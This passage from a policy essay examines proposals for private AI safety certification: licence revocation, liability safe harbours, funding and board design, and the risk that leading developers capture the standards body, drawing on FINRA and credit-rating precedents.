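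This threat works only if revocation is likely enough. Suppose a lax certifier charges $2 million and requires no new safeguards, saving a client $4 million a year. At a 50 per cent chance of having to pay, a year without protection would cost that client $10 million, so the client would choose the lax certifier unless the yearly chance of revocation were above 40 per cent. If the certifier had four such clients and the commission acted only after a disaster, that chance would be about 19 per cent. The commission would therefore have to find lax certifiers through inspections before anyone was hurt. Ball's plan includes periodic audits of the certifiers, which may matter more than the threat of collective punishment.

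The commission might also hesitate to revoke the licence of a certifier that covered most of the industry. It could reduce this problem by limiting the share of leading developers that any one certifier covers, although there are few leading developers to divide among certifiers.

ARI rejects the bargain, saying compliance should give developers neither immunity nor a presumption in their favour. Ball offers some compromises, such as ending the full protection when property damage exceeds $500 million. Courts could also presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless victims prove otherwise. The presumption would preserve some of the pressure from lawsuits, though Ball warns that fewer developers might join.

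None of these versions gives the retailer much protection. They protect the model's developer from liability when others misuse the model. If the retailer's agent wrongly tells a customer that a recalled heater is safe, the customer hasn't misused anything, and the retailer could still be sued. A safe harbour meant to encourage ordinary companies to deploy AI would have to cover those companies too, for the particular use an assessor had tested.

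### The charge of industry capture

Capture means that a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. A captured AI standards body could set lenient tests for its founders, or requirements so expensive that smaller competitors can't meet them. In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Both Gomez and the companies he criticises have a commercial interest in the dispute.

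FINRA's record gives critics some support. It gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted" but labeled none in the first year. Kahn reports that SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigation firms, identified at least 13 it thought deserved the label. A former FINRA enforcement chief has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply.

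A committee with open membership can still be captured. Large companies can employ full-time standards staff, whereas a charity may struggle to send anyone. Mueller and Yoo describe a committee where civil-society groups make up 15 per cent of the participants. The committee can declare consensus even if most of those groups object. Requiring consensus within each stakeholder group would prevent this, but it would also let any stakeholder group block the work.

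Mueller and Yoo's main reply is that companies also influence governments. They cite a study of the US Environmental Protection Agency in which industry groups had 170 times as many informal contacts with the agency as public-interest groups did. They add that chip makers, cloud providers, model developers and firms that build applications have conflicting interests, so they can stop one another from dominating a committee.

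The comparison with government is fair, but the point about conflicting interests is less reassuring for the planned authority because its three founders all sell frontier models. They may disagree about a test that one finds harder than the others do, but they would all save money if the authority required less testing, and they could all gain from a rule that kept newcomers out. Hassabis's exemption for models below the frontier would protect most small developers until they became serious competitors.

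Thomas would address this through the makeup of the board. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry, and he wants a similar public majority for AI. New independent governors would need support from both groups, so industry couldn't choose them alone. A government supervisor would decide which companies count as frontier developers, and could write a rule itself if the board failed to produce an adequate one. The planned authority has no such supervisor, so outsiders would have to rely much more on its board.

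Nguyen and colleagues compare a body funded by AI companies to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated. They want only neutral, non-industry money to fund the definition of "safe". Industry could pay for shared testing equipment, and public-interest organisations would do the evaluations. Thomas accepts industry funding but would collect it through a charge on computing providers, so that no single developer could threaten to withhold its share.

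Manufacturers paid Underwriters Laboratories too, but they paid whatever the result, and insurers who would have to cover fires wanted strict tests. An AI standards body could easily charge for tests regardless of the result. It would be harder to find insurers with the same reason to want strict tests when the victims of a failure are outsiders, or when a safe harbour means nobody has to compensate them.

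The people who run the tests may also hope to work for the companies later. Ball and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar both contributed to the Carnegie study of SB 53, and Ball has since moved to OpenAI and Cuéllar to Anthropic. Such moves are a reason for rules on conflicts of interest, though they don't show that anyone's work was biased. Nguyen and colleagues also want evaluators to have secure careers, so that testing frontier models becomes a profession rather than a step towards a job at a company that makes them.

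Outsiders could judge the planned authority partly by whether it ever fails a model from one of its founding companies, and whether the company then holds that model back. A low failure rate could mean that the authority is lenient or that developers are fixing problems before the final test. The authority could resolve some of that doubt by also publishing the results of first attempts.
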